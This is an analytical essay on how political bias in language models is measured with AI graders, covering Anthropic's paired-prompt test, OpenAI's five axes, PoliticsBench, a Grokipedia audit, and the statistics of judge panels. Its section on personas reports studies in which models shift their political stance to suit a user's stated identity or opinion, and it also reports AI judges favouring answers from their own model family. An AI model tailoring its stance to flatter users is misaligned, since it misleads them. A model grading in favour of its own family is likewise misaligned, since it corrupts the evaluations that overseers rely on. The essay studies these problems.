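Anthropic checked its November 2025 scores this way. They ranged from 66% for Llama 4 to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the test, Paired Prompts. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposite political sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics, mostly from American politics, and nine types of task, including essays, funny stories and research summaries.

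Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses on three criteria. For even-handedness, it read both responses in a pair and chose between "A is better", "B is better" and "similarly helpful". According to the accompanying technical report, Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a pair passes if the grader assigns a probability of at least 0.5 to "similarly helpful". For the other two criteria, opposing perspectives and refusals, the grader rated each response separately from 1 to 5.

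Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing perspectives in 46% of its responses, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. Anthropic treats more acknowledgement of the other side as better, but a response at the top of its scale is so full of hedges that its position is hard to find. Someone who asked for a persuasive essay might reasonably prefer a response that scores lower.

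The even-handedness percentage shows how often a model's two responses differ noticeably in quality, but not which side gets the better one. A model that always wrote the better essay for the left in its failed pairs would get the same percentage as one whose failures were evenly split, so the percentage can't show whether a model leans.

The prompts are mirrored, but nobody knows in advance how good the responses are, so the grader's own lean affects the result. A left-leaning grader would fail some pairs of equally good essays because it preferred the left's, and pass some pairs in which the right's essay was slightly better. It would therefore exaggerate a left-leaning model's bias and hide some of a right-leaning model's.

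A shared blind spot could have the opposite effect. Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support. If Claude doesn't know the argument conservatives find most convincing on some topic, it will leave that argument out of the conservative essay, and a Claude grader may miss the omission and give the essay more credit than it deserves. That is a lean to the right by the definition used here, and it makes a weak conservative essay look equal to a strong progressive one.

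Sonnet 4.5 graded Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 slightly above itself, which is some evidence against simple favouritism. But Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison between companies was not entirely like for like. It ran the Claude models with their usual system prompt, a set of standing instructions that included one to be even-handed, and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt.

### How Anthropic checked the grader

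Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 regrade responses to 250 of the prompts from each model. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Opus 4.1 on 94% of pairs and with GPT-5 on 92%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. Anthropic concludes that the models were substantially more consistent than people. That may be true, but a shared lean could raise any of these three agreement rates, and none of them measures how often the AI graders agreed with the human ones.

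Anthropic also correlated the overall scores that different graders gave to the tested models. For even-handedness, the correlation was above 0.99 between the two Claude graders and 0.86 between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. A high correlation is easy to get with only six models, one of which scored far below the others. Two graders whose scores correlate at 0.86 can still disagree about which models are best. Four of the six models scored within three points of one another, while Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave different verdicts on 8% of pairs.

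Anthropic could read the probabilities that Claude assigned to each option, but GPT-5 returned only its chosen option. To compare the two graders on opposing perspectives, Anthropic lowered the threshold for counting Claude's answer as yes from 0.5 to 0.1, because this gave the best match with GPT-5, and kept 0.5 for the other two criteria. The change makes sense for comparing the graders, but it builds some of the agreement on that criterion into the method. The published percentages for opposing perspectives use 0.5, so they rest on a different threshold from the comparison.

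The graders' disagreements are more informative than their agreement. Their even-handedness scores differed most for Llama 4, and Anthropic read the responses to find out why. According to the appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed. In some of these pairs, one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. It might note that the issue was complex and that people disagreed, without giving details. In others, both sides got real help, but one got deeper arguments, better evidence and a clearer structure.

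Anthropic suggests that Claude gives more weight to whether the two responses are comparable in substance. That seems closer to the rubric, which asks for similar depth and strength of evidence. But Anthropic found the problem only because the graders disagreed. If both had passed the empty responses, agreement would have been higher and nobody would have had a reason to check the grades.

### What 92% agreement amounts to

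Agreement of 92% sounds high, but most pairs pass, and two graders who pass nearly everything will often agree by accident. As an illustration, suppose each grader passes 90% of pairs. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass a pair 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. They would agree on 82% of pairs by chance. The kappa for 92% agreement is then

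(0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56.

Out of 250 pairs, each grader would fail 25, including 15 that both would fail. So GPT-5 would pass 10 of the 25 pairs that Claude failed. A developer looking for a model's biased responses relies on these fail verdicts.

The 90% in this example is an assumption, though the six models' published even-handedness scores average 89.5%. Anthropic's technical report gives actual kappas of 0.55 between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 and 0.76 between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, and describes both as moderate agreement. The higher kappa is between the two models from the same company, which are the two most likely to share a lean.

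Anthropic warns that the verdicts are unbalanced in this way and recommends comparing them with the human figure instead of relying on percentages or kappas. That comparison works only if the human graders passed about as many pairs as the models did, and Anthropic doesn't report their pass rate. The human graders' 85% agreement would correspond to a kappa of only 0.17 if they passed 90% of pairs, but 0.60 if they passed 75%, slightly higher than the kappa between Claude and GPT-5.

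The problem grows as scores approach 100%. In Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026), Mythos 5.1 scores 98.3% for even-handedness without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. When two graders each pass 99% of pairs, they agree on 98% by chance alone.

The September card describes the same 1,350 pairs. Its section on political bias identifies the judge only as "a Claude grader" and reports no new check on it. The gain came mainly from two types of task: funny stories that argue a political position and requests to persuade the user. This suggests that the model's responses really improved, since a more lenient grader would probably have raised scores on other tasks too. But it's unclear whether the same grader produced both the 98.3% and Sonnet 4.5's 94% from 2025. Anthropic notes that routine updates to the evaluation have also changed earlier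 models' results.

Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial on the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that in October Anthropic gave its three 5.5 models an even-handedness score of 99%. The site found no pair count, grader or margin of error in the pages it checked.

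The Stochastic Parrot ran its own test on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 with a judge from outside Anthropic, and the models passed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. The sample is too small to confirm or contradict Anthropic's figure, since even 36 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of about 90%. An outside judge removes one kind of favouritism, but it could still lean the same way as Claude.

### OpenAI's five axes

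In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025), OpenAI grades each answer separately instead of comparing pairs. The evaluation uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five prompts per topic: one neutral, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative, and an emotionally charged version from each side. On immigration, the charged liberal prompt asks why the country funds "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one describes an invasion and asks why the military isn't at the border.

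The grader is GPT-5 thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. It looks for bias along five axes:

| Axis | What counts as bias |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's political viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes |
| User escalation | Echoing and amplifying the user's political stance |
| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own |
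| Asymmetric coverage | Emphasising one view where several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for one side |
| Political refusal | Declining a political question without a valid reason |

It then gives the answer an overall score from 0 (no bias) to 1. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for its o3 model and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and scores about 30% lower for the two GPT-5 models than for their predecessors. It also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses show any political bias. OpenAI points out that this figure is low partly because few users ask politically slanted questions. The figure therefore doesn't show how the model treats users who do.

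GPT-5 thinking was both the grader and one of the models tested. The two GPT-5 models may be less biased than o3 and GPT-4o, but a grader biased toward its own phrasing would produce the same result. Anthropic's test included competitors' models, two of which beat the grader, while OpenAI's post covers only OpenAI's models.

OpenAI wrote reference answers that illustrate its standard of objectivity. It used them to guide the grader and to check the grader's accuracy while refining the instructions. The post describes how the grader works and gives its scores, but includes no accuracy figure or measure of agreement with human raters.

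The reference answers don't score zero. OpenAI attributes this to a strict rubric, which would make it a case of severity, but the answers may instead contain bias that their writers overlooked. Either way, the references could serve as anchors. If the grader gave the references for conservative prompts 0.02 and those for liberal prompts 0.05, a model's scores on liberal prompts would need a larger correction, provided that the references were equally good. Assuming they are equally good brings back the original problem, because OpenAI wrote both the references and the standard they illustrate. A lean in the standard would affect the references, the grader's instructions and the models trained to follow it.

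OpenAI found that charged liberal prompts reduced its models' objectivity more than charged conservative prompts did. This could mean that the models are more likely to go along with liberal users. The liberal prompts might also be more provocative than the conservative ones, or the grader might be more likely to detect bias in answers to them. The scores alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

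### A balanced answer that scored left of centre

In *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026), a test of political values in eight models, three judges agreed closely on where a balanced answer belongs on the political scale, but their placement was strange. The models acted out 20 scenarios, such as a city installing AI cameras to stop muggings. Each scenario has four stages, with increasing pressure to take a side. The judges then scored the responses from 0 to 20 on ten traits. Five are treated as left-wing, such as egalitarianism, and five as right-wing, such as respect for tradition. A formula combines the trait scores into a single score from −100 (right) to +100 (left).

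Khetan and Khetan tried to avoid a shared lean by choosing judges from across the political range they had observed in the models. Grok 4.1 was the furthest right, GPT-4.1 mini was the furthest left, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in between. The judges' weighted kappas were between 0.84 and 0.91, much higher than those between Anthropic's graders. But they acknowledge that the range came from the same experiment's scores, so it shows only the models' positions relative to one another.

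They also gave the judges three control answers of known slant, which is the step that most evaluations skip.

| Control answer | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly left-leaning | +50.1 | 7.8 |
| Balanced | +15.5 | 1.6 |
| Clearly right-leaning | −62.3 | 10.6 |

The judges separated the three answers easily, so they can recognise a strong slant. But they placed the balanced answer 15.5 points to the left, and its scores varied the least of the three, so anyone looking only at agreement would have trusted this result the most.

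Khetan and Khetan conclude that current AI judges don't treat neutrality as the exact centre of the scale. The judges may share a lean, but this score could also come from a judge that applied left-wing labels too readily, or from a control answer that was not quite balanced. One balanced text isn't enough to tell which. The right-leaning control scored further from zero than the left-leaning one. Khetan and Khetan read this as a strong penalty on right-wing responses, but the right-leaning control may simply have been the more extreme text.

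A third explanation is the scale itself. Its five left-wing traits include "nuanced pragmatism", defined as a tendency to balance competing values and practical consequences. Its five right-wing traits include "moral certainty", which means confident moral judgment with little acknowledgement of ambiguity. A balanced answer will almost by definition score high on the first and low on the second, and the formula counts both scores as evidence that the answer is left-wing.

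The formula subtracts 10 from each trait score, multiplies the result by the trait's weight and adds up the ten products. The weights are +0.875 for nuanced pragmatism and −1 for moral certainty. Suppose a perfectly neutral answer gets 18 for nuanced pragmatism, 2 for moral certainty and the midpoint of 10 for everything else. The other eight traits contribute nothing, and the total is

(18 − 10) × 0.875 + (2 − 10) × (−1) = 7 + 8 = +15.

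So the scale could account for nearly all of the 15.5 points even if the judges and the control answer were neutral. The trait scores in this example are invented, but the same effect appears in the real data. In one set of results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 17.75 for nuanced pragmatism, which contributed 6.8 of the 27.6 points that put it on the left.

Removing those two traits and rescoring the controls would test this explanation. Testing the other two would take a larger set of texts, by different writers, that readers from both sides had accepted as balanced. Khetan and Khetan suggest reversing the scale so that the left is negative, which would show whether the judges are just more likely to give positive numbers.

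How far a model appears to lean depends on where the centre is set. Seven of the eight models had average scores between about +25 and +39, which looks strongly left-wing when measured from zero, but they are 9 to 23 points left of the balanced answer. Grok averaged −7.8, which is too close to zero to count as a reliable lean, but it is 23 points right of the balanced answer, a gap of more than three standard errors. The judges' high agreement does not show which centre is correct, so it cannot settle whether Grok is neutral or right-wing.

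### Is there a neutral point to lean from?

Some political scientists would say that searching for the true centre is a mistake. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, point out that bias in statistics means distance from a true value. Political neutrality has no clear definition, so in their view political bias can't have one either. Anthropic also acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it.

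Aldahoul and colleagues compared 43 models with people instead of looking for a neutral point. They had the models vote on bills from Congress and cases from the Supreme Court and answer questions from a national survey, then placed the models on the same scales as real legislators, justices and voters. Most models looked moderate overall, but only because their strongly partisan positions on different topics cancelled out. The same model could be further left than strong Democrats on one issue and further right than strong Republicans on another.

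If judges grade in the same way and all share the pattern, neither their agreement nor a single left-right average will reveal it.

The lack of a definition doesn't make a shared lean meaningless, because the argument from the scores works with any standard of quality the tester chooses. All the judges may depart from that standard by the same amount, and their agreement won't show how far. The objection does rule out calling a judge "neutral" without naming the standard. A developer can always report how much two judges differ in lean, because that requires no standard.

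Fisher and colleagues take the objection further in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025). They argue that an AI system can't avoid taking some position on a political topic, because even staying silent can favour a side. Training data and the people who rate a model's responses also add biases, often unintentionally. Fisher and colleagues add that even evaluating neutrality is often impossible in theory, which directly challenges anyone who publishes a neutrality score.

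They still think developers should approximate neutrality, because doing so can be useful even if full neutrality is unattainable. The idea draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality comes in degrees. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) lists the eight techniques they propose. Four apply to single outputs: refusing, avoiding the issue, presenting a range of reasonable views, and being open about any slant. Three apply to a whole system, and the last is to have multiple systems with different outlooks. Each technique has a drawback. For example, a model that refuses is safe but not very useful, and one that presents every reasonable view may overwhelm the reader.

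These techniques can help explain why Anthropic's two graders disagreed. A response that says only that an issue is complex is avoiding it, while a pair of substantial responses is closer to presenting a range of views. GPT-5 sometimes graded avoidance as even-handed, but Claude did not. So the graders disagreed at least partly about which approximation of neutrality should count, and a developer can settle that question by specifying one in the rubric. The federal rules on AI procurement don't specify one, so two vendors could both report high neutrality scores for models that behave quite differently.

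The philosopher John Rawls also distinguished between neutral procedures, neutral aims and neutral effects. A procedure is neutral if it treats the sides alike, an aim is neutral if nobody designs the system to favour a side, and an effect is neutral if no side ends up better off. Rawls thought neutral effects were impossible. Anthropic's paired prompts test something close to a neutral procedure, since they are used to check whether opposite requests get equally good help. A model could score 100% and still move its readers to the left or right, for instance because more people from one side use it. The score was never designed to measure effects, so leaving them out isn't a flaw, but a buyer shouldn't treat a high score as a guarantee of neutral effects.

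### When equal scores are the mistake

Another objection is that neutrality, even if it has a meaning, doesn't require equal scores. Judge D's unequal averages were fair because one side made more errors, and unequal averages can also be fair when one side has better evidence. Suppose we give a model a pair of prompts, one for research showing that rent caps raise rents in uncapped flats and one for research showing that they don't. If nine good studies found a rise and one did not, an honest model will write a longer and better-supported answer to the first prompt. Under Anthropic's rubric, the grader checks for similar strength of evidence, so it might fail the pair. To pass, the model would have to leave out good studies on one side or overstate weak ones on the other.

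If a panel agreed on equal scores for such a pair, every judge would then be wrong. The panel that gave everyone a 4 and a 3 made the opposite mistake, and checking whether judges agree can't reveal either one.

The objection is strong for requests about evidence but weaker for many other tasks in the test. Users want a persuasive essay to argue well and a funny story to entertain, and a model can do both equally well for either side, even when one side has the harder case to make. Anthropic's rubric partly reflects this by scoring creative work on originality and execution, and explanations on accuracy and thoroughness. A developer could go further and report results by type of task, expecting equal quality for both sides in essays and stories but checking answers about research against the published studies.

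That leaves the questions on which experts disagree about the evidence or how to weigh it against other considerations. As with disputed factual claims, the tester can calculate the lean by each side's standard, and sometimes both show a lean in the same direction. Take the panel that gives left-wing answers a 4 and right-wing answers a 3. If left-wing raters think the answers deserve 3.8 and 3.4, the judges lean left by 0.6 points. If right-wing raters think they deserve 3.3 and 3.7, the judges lean left by 1.4. The raters disagree about which answers are better, but the judges favour the left by either standard. If the left-wing raters had said 4.2 and 3.0 instead, the judges would lean right by 0.2 by their standard, and the tester could only report both figures and say whose standard produced each.

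## Panels of judges, how to choose them and combine their scores

Averaging several judges' scores is the usual remedy for an unreliable judge, but it removes only some kinds of error. Suppose an answer deserves a 3, and three judges miss by +0.6, −0.4 and +0.1 for unrelated reasons. Their average is off by only 0.1. Opposite biases can also cancel out, so if one judge scores left-wing answers half a point too high and another scores them half a point too low, their average is right. But if every judge scores left-wing answers half a point too high, the average will also be half a point too high.

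### The effective number of judges

Real judges share some errors and not others. If each judge's errors have variance *v*, and any two judges' errors correlate at *r*, the average of *n* judges has an error variance of (*v* / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). With *m* fully independent judges, it would be *v* / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the panel's effective number of judges:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

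Three judges whose errors correlate at 0.6 are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.6), or about 1.4, independent judges. Ten such judges are equivalent to about 1.6, and adding more can't raise the figure above 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7.

A developer needs trusted scores to calculate *r*, because it is a correlation between errors. In the first invented example, judges B and C each scored the left a point too high and the right a point too low, so their errors correlate at 1 and the pair counts as one judge. The formula doesn't account for an error that is the same on every answer, so a panel whose members are all a point too harsh can have a high effective number of judges and still score a point too low on average.

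A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for current models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had judges choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. The table shows results for 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for judges.

| Panel | Error correlation | Effective number | Average judge's accuracy | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
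| Five small open-weight models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 66% | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 0.42 | 1.6 | 87% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
| The 11 models above together | 0.19 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

The strongest judges made the fewest errors but shared more of them. Adding weak judges to strong ones raised the effective number of judges, because the two groups' errors had little in common, but the three strongest judges still gave the most accurate majority. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the mixed panel was instead the most accurate, at 71%. The majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok, whose errors correlated at 0.60, was right 68% of the time, below the three judges' average of 71%.

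An earlier study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), tested many more models, 71 in all, on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models used as judges accepted wrong answers that matched their own, so they overrated models weaker than themselves, particularly related models. Rao and Callison-Burch found correlated errors even between language models and "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of judge.

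These tests have answer keys, so their figures don't carry over directly to political answers.

### A panel against its best member

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and the most common label counted as correct. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was correct 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On a second set of items, the best single judge beat the majority vote, 84.2% to 77.7%.

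All nine judges agreed on 319 items, but they were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46. Weighting votes by each judge's accuracy, or combining them with more elaborate methods, closed at most 11% of the gap between this panel and an independent one. That figure excludes one unstable method, which did better on one dataset and worse on another.

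These results seem to contradict *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024), which found that panels of smaller models beat a single large judge. Kohli explains that the earlier paper compared panels with the average judge, which a panel beats easily because individual judges' quirks cancel out. A developer can find the best judge only by testing candidates on trusted answers. Without such answers, a panel is safer because it avoids relying entirely on the worst judge.

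### Three calls, spent two ways

A developer with a budget for three calls per answer can use one judge three times or three judges once each. Sunkavalli's study of Portuguese essays lets us compare these options because every judge scored each essay three times. The study split the variance in the scores by source.

| Source | Variance | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Essays and their set topics | 14,552 | Differences between essays, which the scores are meant to show |
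| Judge | 4,048 | Severity |
| Judge × topic | 245 | Severity that changes with the set topic |
| Judge × essay | 3,471 | Lasting disagreements about particular essays |
| Repeat | 1,877 | Changes when the same judge rescores the same essay |

Dependability is the share of the variance in the final scores that comes from the essays. Asking one judge three times divides only the repeat variance by three:

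4,048 + 245 + 3,471 + 1,877 / 3 = 8,390, and 14,552 / (14,552 + 8,390) = 0.63.

Asking three judges once divides all four sources of error by three:

(4,048 + 245 + 3,471 + 1,877) / 3 = 3,214, and 14,552 / (14,552 + 3,214) = 0.82.

A single call gives 0.60, and unlimited calls to one judge would reach only 0.65. These figures measure whether a different judge would give the same score. Sunkavalli's finding that most judges need just one call uses a narrower measure, which counts only how much a judge's score varies when the call is repeated.

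A dependability of 0.82 means that another three judges of the same kind would probably give similar scores, though the scores may still be wrong. Eleven of the 12 judges were harsher than the human reference, and the 12 together averaged 88 points below it. If the human reference is sound, adding similar judges would bring a panel closer to an average that is 88 points too low. An error that all judges share creates no variance between them. If that error favours some essays over others, the calculation counts it in the first row, as a difference between essays.

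### Which judge scores which answers

The calculation assumes that the same judges score every answer. Suppose three companies' models each write 100 answers of equal quality, and one of three judges scores a point lower than the other two.

| Design | Calls | Effect of the harsh judge |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed: every judge scores all 300 answers | 900 | Lowers every model's average by a third of a point |
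| Linked: each judge scores one model's answers, and all three also score the same 30, ten from each model | 360 | Lowers one model's average by a point, but the 30 shared answers reveal the difference |
| Random split: each judge scores a random third of each model's answers | 300 | Lowers every model's average by about a third of a point, but is unfair to individual answers |
| Unlinked: each judge scores one model's answers | 300 | Lowers one model's average by a point, and the scores can't show why |

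In a crossed design, where every judge scores every essay, differences in judge severity also don't affect the ranking. Leaving out the judge variance of 4,048 raises the dependability of the essay ranking to 0.77 for one judge asked three times and 0.89 for three judges.

Developers can end up with an unlinked panel by accident if they replace a judge halfway through a project or compare their own score with one that a rival published. Refusals can also leave gaps. If the harshest judge refuses to score inflammatory answers, the average scores for those answers will be too high. In a linked design, the shared answers should come from both political sides, because a judge may be harsher on one side than the other.

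### Different developers and related judges

Choosing judges from different developers does little to make their errors independent. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of strong models from different companies correlated at 0.42 on average, and those of Google's three models at 0.40. A mixed panel does help with judges' tendency to favour models from their own family.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured how much judges favour their own model family. Judges from four open-weight families compared answers from every pair of families. The study tested whether a family's answers did better with the related judge than with the other three. All four families' answers did, by 3.4 percentage points for Llama and 7.6 to 8.4 for the rest. Controlling for human verdicts on a subset of the answers did not shrink the effect. A simpler method is to check whether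 a judge supports its own family more than the others, but a judge from the strongest family would then look biased just for recognising good answers. By that method, Qwen's judge favoured its family by 16 points and Yi's did not favour its family at all.

The judges also predicted their own family's text more easily, which statistically accounted for 61% of the effect, though this doesn't prove that familiarity caused it. *Play Favorites* (2025) found family bias in GPT and Claude judges but none in Llama or Mistral ones, so developers should measure it for the judges they use. In Awuni and colleagues' study, replacing a panel balanced across families with other panels changed 18.5% of the pairwise results.

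Excluding each model's related judges from its panel breaks the crossed design. Suppose four companies' judges score four companies' models, and no judge scores its own company's model. If company A's judge is a point too harsh, it lowers the three rival models' averages by a third of a point each but doesn't affect A's own model, which then looks better by comparison. Using judges from outside all the tested families avoids this. Where that isn't possible, the developer can keep the full panel, correct for severity, and report the results with and without the related judges.

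### Opposed leans and the Grokipedia audit

Another approach is to pick judges that lean in different directions, as Khetan and Khetan did for *PoliticsBench*. The leans cancel only if the total lean to the left equals the total lean to the right. Leans of 0.8 and 0.1 points to the left and 0.3 to the right still leave the panel's average 0.2 points to the left. A developer who has measured each judge's lean could correct it directly.

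Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, used a panel of this kind to compare articles on 1,394 members of government, from 145 countries, who each have an article in both encyclopedias. xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia, and its model Grok writes the articles. Four judges (Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4, Mistral Medium 3.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) each rated every article once, on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour. The distances in the table run from 0 (neutral) to 2 (strongly biased either way).

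| Judge | Grokipedia rated neutral | Wikipedia rated neutral | Grokipedia, average distance from neutral | Wikipedia, average distance from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 15.2% | 34.7% | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Grok | 65.6% | 70.0% | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Mistral | 79.2% | 86.7% | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek | 84.1% | 89.7% | 0.20 | 0.13 |

In a panel of four AI judges that rated Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles for bias, Claude rated 25% of the articles neutral and DeepSeek rated 87% neutral. All four judges gave the same rating to only 24% of the articles, and the weighted kappas between pairs of judges ranged from 0.36 to 0.62. Any claim about how many articles are biased therefore depends mostly on the judge. On average, the panel rated 61% of Grokipedia articles and 70% of Wikipedia articles neutral, but without Claude those averages would have been 76% and 82%. The comparison between the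 encyclopedias is more reliable because every judge rated Grokipedia more biased.

Favouritism can't explain why Grok rated its own encyclopedia as worse than Wikipedia, although Grok also found the smallest difference, as a slightly partial judge would. All four judges could share a preference for Wikipedia, so Vlahos and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the patterns come from the articles and not from the judges' bias. The prompt's definition of neutrality came from Wikipedia's own policy. Removing the definition for 100 pairs of articles left 86% of the ratings unchanged, but the models may have learned from Wikipedia what a neutral encyclopedia sounds like. No human raters checked the scores.

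The audit also compared the ratings with political scientists' assessments of each politician's party. Relative to Wikipedia, Grokipedia was 0.23 points more favourable to politicians for each standard deviation their party was further right on economics, and 0.17 points less favourable for each standard deviation their party was more supportive of LGBT equality. These are the audit's findings best protected from judge bias, because subtracting one article's rating from the other's for the same politician removes any fixed lean for or against that politician, even one that all four judges share.

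### One model with several political personas

A developer who can't find a right-leaning judge might prompt one model to score first as a conservative and then as a progressive. This works only if the prompts change the scores the way real partisans' views would. Real partisans differ, but sometimes only slightly. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), annotators further to the right were more likely to label election posts as hate speech, with a correlation of about 0.14.

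Giving a model different personas often changes its judgments even less. *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025) gave one model 60 personas from the four quarters of a political map. Personas from different quarters agreed about as often as those from the same quarter. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025) used six models and only the most extreme of 200,000 personas. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the personas differed in how readily they called content harmful. On political material they also tended to defend their own side.

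*Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) compared personas with voters more directly. It presented posts by three Spanish party leaders to 791 personas and varied the author's name. Left-wing personas were easier on the Socialist leader Pedro Sánchez, and right-wing personas were easier on the conservative Alberto Núñez Feijóo. The personas ranked the leaders in the same order as voters did in surveys, but the differences between leaders were not the same size as in the surveys.

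Personas may affect what a model writes more than how it scores. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026), an assigned persona explained 11% to 25% of the variance in the political stance of five models' responses.

A persona can therefore suggest which way a partisan would move a score, but not how far. All the personas also share one model's knowledge and blind spots. They are more useful as a stress test, since a score that changes with the persona needs a human check.

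### Mean, median, vote or adjusted mean

In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues measured how far 13 models change their political stance to suit a user who reveals an identity or an opinion. Three AI judges scored each response from −10 (left) to +10 (right), and the study used the mean. The judges also checked each response for four types of bias, and the study counted a type as present if at least two judges flagged it. By this measure, the share of responses that left out one side's facts or arguments rose from 9% to 28% when the user stated an opinion.

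The judges ranked the baseline responses almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.91. For the change in stance after a user revealed both an identity and an opinion, the correlations fell to between 0.38 and 0.76. On 100 of those responses, the correlation between the panel's mean score and that of three human raters was 0.63. Fu and colleagues assume that each judge's bias stays about the same in every condition, so that subtracting the baseline removes it. Subtraction works for a fixed lean, but not if a judge compresses the scale or detects slant more readily on one side, because user pressure moves the responses along the scale. Two of the judges, GPT-OSS 120B and Gemma 4 31B, were also among the models tested.

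The example below uses invented scores to compare four ways of combining a panel's scores. Over many answers that all the judges scored, Judge G is a point more lenient than the panel average, Judge H matches it and Judge K is a point harsher. An answer passes the vote if most judges give it at least a 3.

| Answer | G | H | K | Mean | Median | Majority vote | Severity-adjusted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
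| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | pass | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | refused | 3.5 | 3.5 | pass | 3 |
| 3 | refused | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | tie | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3.3 | 4 | pass | 3.3 |

The first three answers are equally good by every judge's own standard, but their mean and median scores change depending on which judge is missing. The adjusted mean, which subtracts one point from G's scores and adds one to K's, stays at 3. Adjusting for severity helps only when scores are missing, because when all three judges score an answer, the adjustments add up to zero and the adjusted mean equals the ordinary mean.

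On the fourth answer, K's score is two points below the others even after the adjustment. The median doesn't depend on how low K's score is, and the vote treats this answer the same as the first. This helps if K misread the answer, but it discards important information if K alone noticed that the main opposing argument was missing. None of the four methods removes a lean that all three judges share.

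Hossain and colleagues found that no fixed rule for combining judges' verdicts worked best for every pattern of shared errors, and they recommend using a small set of trusted examples to choose one. When they tried this on eight sets of factual claims, they selected a plain majority vote every time. For scores on a scale, the severity-adjusted mean seems a sensible default, with the median as a check for odd scores from a single judge.

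### When to report disagreement

Averaging judges' scores is better suited to random variation than to consistent disagreement between judges. In Sunkavalli's data, consistent disagreements about particular essays accounted for nearly twice as much variance as repeat scoring (3,471 against 1,877). Much of the variation that a panel averages away therefore comes from consistent differences in how judges read an essay.

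In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners gave one Thai bar-exam answer a 1, a 7 and an 8, on a point the regulations didn't cover. The mean is 5.3, a score none of them would have defended. Three AI judges gave the same answer between 5.5 and 6, close to the human mean, but none took the strict examiner's view. Selecting AI judges for their agreement with that mean would exclude any judge that shared the strict examiner's view.

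A developer can repeat each judge's call and correct for severity to see whether the judges still disagree about an answer. If a large gap remains, the separate scores belong in the results, along with any edit to the answer that closes the gap. Suppose two judges give an answer on rent caps a 4 and the third gives it a 2, but the third raises its score to 4 when the answer is edited to mention tenants' fear of eviction. Readers given these details can decide whether the omission matters, which they couldn't do from an average of 3.3.

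## Calibration against human raters

The 12 judges in Sunkavalli's audit averaged 88 points below the human reference, a gap that no method of averaging their scores would have revealed. Calibration measures this kind of gap by having human raters score a sample of answers, called anchors. The developer then uses the differences between the human and judge scores on the anchors to adjust the judge's scores for all the other answers.

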